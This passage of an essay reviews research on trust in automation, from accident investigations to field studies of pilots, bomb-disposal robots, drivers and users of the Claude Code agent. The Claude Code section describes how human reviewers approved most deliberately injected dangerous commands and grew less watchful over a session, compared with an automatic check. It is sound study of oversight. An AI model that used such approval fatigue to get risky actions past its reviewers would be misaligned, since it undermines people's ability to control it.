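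In both cases, the NTSB concluded that the driver was distracted and relied too much on BlueCruise. In San Antonio, it also named the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. In Philadelphia, the other factors were the driver's speed, alcohol (its effects possibly made worse by cannabis), and Ford's failure to integrate speed limits properly into the system.

The evidence of distraction is much stronger than the evidence of overreliance. The NTSB inferred that the San Antonio driver knew the system and its limits because he had owned the car from new and driven it more than 11,000 miles. But long ownership would not have taught him about a limit that the manual omitted unless he had encountered it. People also look at navigation screens when they are steering for themselves. The NTSB could not establish how familiar the Philadelphia driver was with BlueCruise,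 and alcohol and the phone might explain her failure to react even if she did not particularly trust the car.

### What accident reports can and cannot establish

Accident reports are good evidence about how failures happen. Few experimenters would think to test a navigation alarm that compares two readings containing the same error, or a warning timer that a 0.2-second glance can reset. Investigators can also find out what a manual or training course left out, which participants in an experiment could not report if they had never known it. One well-documented accident is enough to show that a particular kind of failure is possible.

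Accident investigations cannot show how often human-machine teams fail, because investigators choose cases that ended badly. The Royal Majesty's officers had dealt with earlier GPS interruptions without an accident. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely. Their written report did not mention the stall warning or that they had switched off the motor. Investigators would probably not have studied that flight if the aircraft had not crashed the next day.

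Ford reported 35 crashes involving partial automation to the US road safety regulator between July 2021 and December 2025, three of them fatal. The count is probably incomplete, since Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from the driver's post on an online forum and of the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB. Even a complete count would not show how often drivers look away without crashing. Long-term studies of users are better suited to measuring that.

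None of these investigations measured trust. Investigators inferred it from what operators did and what they said afterwards, sometimes when they risked prosecution or losing their careers. The Royal Majesty's second officer may have lied about the buoy because he trusted the GPS, or because he was afraid to admit to the captain that he had missed it. The reports offer even less evidence about emotional trust. A driver who likes the car, one who has good reason to think it reliable and one who is bored may all have the same recorded eye movements.

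### Hindsight

People who know how events ended tend to think the outcome was easier to foresee than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this in experiments published in 1975, in which participants told the outcome of a historical event judged it more likely than those who weren't told. Accident investigators always know the outcome. They can list the red lights, the missing buoy and the discoloured water together, whereas the second officer encountered them one at a time over about two hours, beside a map that showed the ship on course. They also know that the chief officer's radar target was the wrong buoy, but he took it as evidence that the GPS was right.

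Comparing people who faced the same situation can reduce this bias. The driver who avoided the Honda in San Antonio did not know that a crash would follow, so her reaction is some evidence that an attentive driver could have avoided it too. The earlier Lion Air crew shows that pilots could save the aircraft without knowing about MCAS. Neither comparison is exact, because the driver was controlling her own speed and the earlier crew had an extra pilot.

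### Does "overtrust" blame the operator?

Calling an accident a case of overtrust can imply that the operator's character was at fault. In 2004 the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel criticised "complacency" as a label that seems to explain accidents but mostly renames them. If the only evidence that a crew was complacent is that they missed a failure, complacency cannot also explain why they missed it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish later used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they only partly controlled, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

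The objection is clearly right about the Lion Air crash, since the pilots could not have overtrusted a function they did not know existed. It is also persuasive in the Patriot case, where the army had trained its operators to trust the software. Investigators do not always agree about blame. In their 2022 final report, the Ethiopian investigators named MCAS as the most probable cause of the second 737 MAX crash. The NTSB accepted that MCAS was part of the cause but argued that the pilots could have recovered by following existing procedures.

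The NTSB titled its press release "Automation Overreliance Contributed to Two Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes", which directs attention to the drivers, but all six new recommendations are for Ford or the federal government. They include better driver monitoring, guidelines for manufacturers and requirements to record crash data. A Ford spokesperson told CNN that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That can be true even if the design encourages drivers to look away, because a machine can work as intended and still be easy to misunderstand.

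Investigators who find that an operator trusted a machine too much must still decide whether the operator or the designer should have prevented that. The NTSB listed the Royal Majesty officers' overreliance on automation first among the probable causes, but it also judged that the ship would probably not have grounded if the automation had been properly designed around its operators. Both findings can be correct. To judge how responsible an operator was, investigators also need to know what the operator had been told, which warnings the operator received and whether there was time to act on them.

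By that test, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado bears much less responsibility than the Royal Majesty's second officer, who had a working backup receiver and direct warnings from his lookouts. Poor design does not excuse every operator. The Philadelphia driver was drunk and speeding, and prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence. Newsday reported in March 2026 that the case was still pending.

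## Field studies of operators at work

Field researchers interview or survey people who use a machine in their ordinary work, or analyse logs of what those people did. They seldom have a control group and cannot schedule a failure, but they can find out what happens to trust over months. Participants in most of the experiments used their machine for only an hour or two and lost little when it failed. Accident investigators study real danger, but only after something has gone badly wrong.

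### Fighter pilots and a system that overrules them

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground. It rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot. It is meant for pilots who have become disoriented or passed out in a hard turn. The US Air Force introduced it to its F-16s in September 2014, after decades of development. Pilots can switch it off, so it protects only those who trust it enough to leave it on. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of safety slides, presents the system's long-delayed introduction as a case in which distrust of automation led to deaths.

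Earlier systems were prone to false alarms and only warned the pilot, which did not help if the pilot was unconscious. The developers of Auto-GCAS therefore had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up at the last moment they found comfortable, and set the system to act later than that. If pilots always pulled up at least 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment (an invented figure), the system could wait until 1.5 seconds remained. A pilot who was conscious and knew where the ground was would already have pulled up, so an activation is strong evidence that the pilot needs help.

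Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base for 20 to 60 minutes each. The pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also trusted it because they had seen it work reliably in tests and because its manoeuvre was the one they had learned in training. They valued knowing when it was about to act. Two arrows on the pilot's display move together as a collision approaches and meet when the system takes over.

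The arrows might also encourage overtrust. Lyons and colleagues suggested that pilots could use them to judge how low they can fly, and so take risks that nobody took before the system existed. They did not report any pilot doing this.

Test pilots are not typical users, and they had been able to try Auto-GCAS under controlled conditions. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) describes a four-year study that would follow operational pilots at bases including Aviano in Italy and Osan in South Korea. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews from the study's first year. Pilots generally liked the system and, in the researchers' judgement, trusted it appropriately. They kept what the researchers called a healthy scepticism, but trusted the system more because it had saved lives.

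When the system went wrong, pilots tended to blame the hardware. If a sensor really had failed, this was good calibration, because a broken part on one aircraft is weak evidence of a flaw in the design. But the pilots may also have been explaining failures away, as McAllister expected of people with a strong bond to a colleague. The published summary of the interviews does not show which. Either way, they were more forgiving than a pilot in an earlier study had predicted. That pilot, cited by Hobbs and Li (2023) in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, thought that a single mistake would probably make pilots turn the system off.

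In an online survey of 142 operational fighter pilots, only about 12% had ever experienced an activation of the system. The others had to rely on training, colleagues and stories of confirmed saves. The first save came in Syria within months of the system's introduction. In another, a trainee lost consciousness on a training flight and the aircraft recovered automatically. According to AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, the Air Force later released the cockpit video, so every pilot could watch the system work.

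By 2023, Hobbs and Li could credit the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft. Those saves prove that the system can prevent crashes, but they are weaker evidence of how reliably it does so. Its developers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crash seen in the past. Even if the system had never failed in those years, a version that prevented only 90% would have had a 28% chance (0.9^12) of the same perfect record. Pilots also don't learn from these successes which situations the system would fail in (its error boundary).

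Whether a pilot leaves Auto-GCAS on also reveals little about how much the pilot trusts it. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, a 2025 case study of a flight-test crew, uses a model in which people's behaviour depends on how far their trust is from some threshold. The study applies the model to aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot, but it fits Auto-GCAS too. A pilot's trust could fall a long way after an unwanted activation without reaching the point at which the pilot turns the system off.

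### Paper mills in the 1980s

For *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), Shoshana Zuboff studied workers at paper mills whose managers had moved the controls from the plant floor to computer screens. In her account, operators adjusted gradually. They began by trial and error, came to understand the system, and ended with a kind of faith in it. Some never reached that stage and rejected the automatic controllers. Lee and See cite her work as evidence from outside the laboratory that trust affects whether people use automation.

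Her three stages correspond to performance, process and purpose, the three grounds for trust that Lee and See distinguished. They also run in the opposite order from the one Muir and Moray found in the laboratory, where operators began with faith. This may be because Muir and Moray's participants started with a description of the machine and no experience of using it, while the mill workers had years of experience with the old way of working and could see what they were giving up.

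Fighter pilots could not learn by trial and error in the same way, because they would have had to dive at the ground and wait for the system to intervene. They had to learn from test flights and other pilots' narrow escapes instead.

### Bomb-disposal robots with names

Neither study contains much about feelings. Carpenter (2013), in *The Quiet Professional*, directly asked 23 US military bomb-disposal specialists about theirs in interviews. The specialists used remote-controlled robots on tracks or wheels, with little autonomy, to inspect or dismantle explosives from a safe distance.

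Many of the teams named their robots. One sergeant called his Elly and coaxed it through difficult jobs. Another team shared a truck with a robot called Danielle, so that the team's youngest member would have "a woman to cuddle with at night". When a bomb destroyed a robot, operators described anger, some sadness and relief that it had not been one of them. One Navy chief called a robot a "poor little fella" just after describing it as a machine and a tool.

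Operators could be fond of their robots and still think them unreliable. They complained of dead batteries, lost radio contact and robots that suddenly spun in circles. One said that if his team felt anything towards their robot, it was anger and frustration. Another had never had much confidence in his. In McAllister's survey, by contrast, managers who felt close to a colleague usually thought the colleague competent as well. The operators' accounts are some evidence that people at work can have one kind of trust without the other.

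Attachment to a robot isn't quite the same as emotional trust, though. One soldier kept Fido clean, charged and safely stowed because if anything happened to the robot, "it was your turn". He might have been fond of it, but he also had a good practical reason to look after it. The questionnaire item about feeling a loss if a system were no longer available is ambiguous in the same way.

The operators said that attachment did not change how they used the robots, and that they would always send a robot into danger before a person. When Carpenter asked whether danger to a robot affected his decisions, the sergeant who had named Elly answered "yes and no," but his reason for hesitating was practical. Each robot had its own quirks, and after four months with one he did not want to learn another.

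If attachment did affect decisions in this job, it would probably make people rely on the robot less. An operator who wanted to spare a robot might put on the protective suit and walk to the bomb. A friendly chatbot poses the opposite risk, that people will accept too much of its advice.

The operators' answers are weak evidence that their feelings about the robots had no effect on their decisions. People are poor judges of what influenced a decision, and a bomb technician has reason not to admit to risking a life for a machine. Carpenter found little information on whether these feelings affected missions. According to the University of Washington's *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*, she still wondered whether they might. To find out, researchers would need mission records showing when teams used the robot and when they sent a person.

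At home, where less is at stake, feelings may have more influence. Hobbs and Li describe research in which some owners of Roomba robot vacuums named them and treated them much like pets. These owners tolerated odd behaviour that they would not have accepted from other cleaning robots.

### Drivers who keep using imperfect assistance

Driver assistance gives ordinary people frequent experience of a machine that works most of the time. In a German study, 30 people with no experience of such systems rode in a Mercedes that drives itself on certain stretches of motorway. Their trust rose significantly after one drive.

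In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (2015), Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues reported on 15 people who each made ten drives with adaptive cruise control. Trust rose at first and levelled off after about the fifth drive. The drivers had read the manual at the start, but limitations they never encountered on the road tended to drop out of their mental models. A driver can therefore forget some of a system's limitations by the tenth drive while trust stays high.

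Drivers who encounter failures in driving automation often keep using it. In 2016 Murat Dikmen and Catherine Burns published an online survey of Tesla owners who used Autopilot, which steers and controls speed. Failures such as losing track of the lane were very common, yet owners did not regard them as risky. Most also stressed that drivers must stay alert and know the system's limits.

These answers could come from well-calibrated users. Someone who has corrected the steering twenty times on faded lane markings knows that the system fails there and that an attentive driver can handle it. The answers could equally come from people who have grown used to a danger because nothing bad has happened yet. A survey can't separate the two groups, because both would report many failures and little worry. Recordings of where drivers look as they approach faded markings would be more informative. The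 software has also changed a lot since 2016, so the survey doesn't show how often today's cars fail.

### Programmers and their AI agents

The largest body of recent data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. When Anthropic collected the first of these data, the agent asked permission before each action unless the user had turned on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in more than 40%.

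Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn is the work the agent does between one stop and the next.) Anthropic suggests that the experienced users had changed how they supervise, letting the agent work and stepping in when something went wrong instead of checking each step in advance.

That would be a sensible strategy, but the same figures could arise even if experienced users were no more watchful. Users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing permission, while those who let it run have to interrupt it. Suppose users at every level of experience interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they do not. The overall rate would be 5% if 20% of turns ran without approval, and 9% if 40% did. The whole increase could therefore come from experienced users letting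 the agent run without approval more often.

Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than to correct them. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help.

Other figures in the same analysis give mixed evidence of calibrated trust. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, as they should when a machine improves. But among outside customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on the most complex. If complex tasks go wrong more often, people should be more involved in them, though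 it is also harder to approve every step of a long job.

There is clearer evidence of habit in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which argues for replacing most requests for permission with an automatic check. Users approved 97% of these requests. That alone proves little, since a careful reviewer of mostly safe commands would also approve most of them. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command. It then ran the automatic check on the same commands:

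| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

*The figures inside the table follow from the totals that Anthropic reports.*

Testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the check caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline resembles the complacency that experimenters found in the 1990s.

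The table also shows that the testers would have added little to the check. They caught six of the 116 commands that the check allowed, but would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the check's. A human reviewer is most useful on the cases the machine gets wrong, and these reviewers did worse than usual on those cases.

Anthropic was arguing for its own feature, and the testers were not working on their own code. Programmers whose own files were at risk might read more carefully, but the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. The company also found that, among sessions its safety system had flagged, serious harm the user had not asked for was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than with the automatic check (2.4%). Users had chosen their own mode in those sessions, so differences in their work may explain part of the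 gap.

Users of Claude Code approve plans less readily than commands, rejecting 39% of the plans the agent proposes. They seem to review plans attentively but approve commands by habit. A plan is short, comes at a natural pause and concerns what the user wants, which the user knows better than the agent does. A request to run a command interrupts other work and often resembles many earlier ones.

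Researchers cannot call the first of these good calibration without knowing how many of the rejected plans were bad and how many of the accepted ones were good, which the logs published so far do not show. The logs are also becoming harder to interpret. Since August 2026, new sessions on several of Anthropic's subscription plans have used the automatic check unless the user chooses otherwise, so a user who lets the agent run may trust it or may never have opened the settings.

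### Does trust in AI decline with use?

Increasing use of automatic approval is hard to reconcile with a claim in *AI-teaming*, a short review of research on teams that include an AI. Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024) write that trust in AI tends to decline over time because people overestimate AI at first, whereas trust in human teams grows.

Schmutz and colleagues cite two sources for the decline in trust. Glikson and Woolley's 2020 review found a decline for virtual agents and embedded AI, but found that trust in robots tended to start low and rise with experience. In a 2019 experiment by Nathan McNeese and colleagues, teams flew a simulated drone with a supposed AI pilot, played by a hidden person. Trust in the pilot fell over time in both good and bad teams. For the growth of trust between people, Schmutz and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by de Jong, Dirks and Gillespie, but it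 examined whether teams with more trust perform better, not whether trust grows.

In the field studies, trust mostly rose rather than declined. It rose among users of adaptive cruise control and the Mercedes, and Auto-GCAS came to be trusted after a long history of distrust. The Claude Code logs measure reliance rather than trust, but experienced users relied on the tool more.

Schmutz and colleagues' explanation is better than their generalisation. Experience should lower people's trust in a machine if they trust it too much at first, and raise it if they trust it too little. Trust fell in a laboratory team whose members had just heard that their pilot was an AI, and rose among drivers who were nervous about taking their hands off the wheel. Both groups could have been moving towards an accurate level of trust. Trust is also more likely to decline in a machine that stays the same than in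 a coding agent that its developer replaces with a better one every few months.

### Where field and laboratory disagree

The field studies agree with the experiments on several points. False alarms damage trust, as the test pilots confirmed, and people check a machine less when it has rarely needed checking. A failure in one machine also doesn't necessarily lower trust in similar ones. Joseph Lyons and colleagues studied fighter pilots working with several drones in a simulator and found no evidence that an unreliable drone lowered pilots' trust in the others, according to PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*. Process-plant experiments in the 1990s had found the same for separate controllers.

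Laboratory and field studies disagree most about single failures. In the laboratory, trust usually drops sharply after a failure, while F-16 pilots and Tesla owners described failures without much loss of trust. Part of the difference probably comes from when the questions are asked. An experimenter who asks for a rating after every trial will detect a ten-minute drop in trust that an interviewer who visits once a year will miss. Operators at work have also seen the machine succeed more often, and they may have a mechanic who can tell them what broke, whereas a participant in an experiment sees only that the machine was wrong.

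The other likely reason is that people who lost their trust may no longer be in the sample. Suppose 100 people start using a machine, and all rate their trust at 60 out of 100. A year later, half rate their trust at 80. The other half have fallen to 30 and stopped using the machine. Average trust has dropped to 55, but a survey of current users would show a rise from 60 to 80.

This problem is serious for the Tesla survey, whose respondents had chosen the car and still used its features. It may be worse for the Claude Code logs. The analysis of automatic approval covered people who had signed up since 19 September 2025 and appeared in the logs in February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Programmers who tried the agent, found a serious bug in its work and went back to writing their own code appear among the new users but not the experienced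 ones.

Missing the people who stopped using a machine biases a study less when operators cannot leave. A bomb technician has to work with the robot the military supplies, and an F-16 pilot who dislikes Auto-GCAS can switch it off but still flies the aircraft and can be interviewed. That may be why Carpenter heard so many complaints about unreliable robots, while surveys of people who chose their machines find mostly satisfied users. A comparable study of AI agents would follow everyone who signs up, including those who stop after a week, and ask the ones who left what went wrong.
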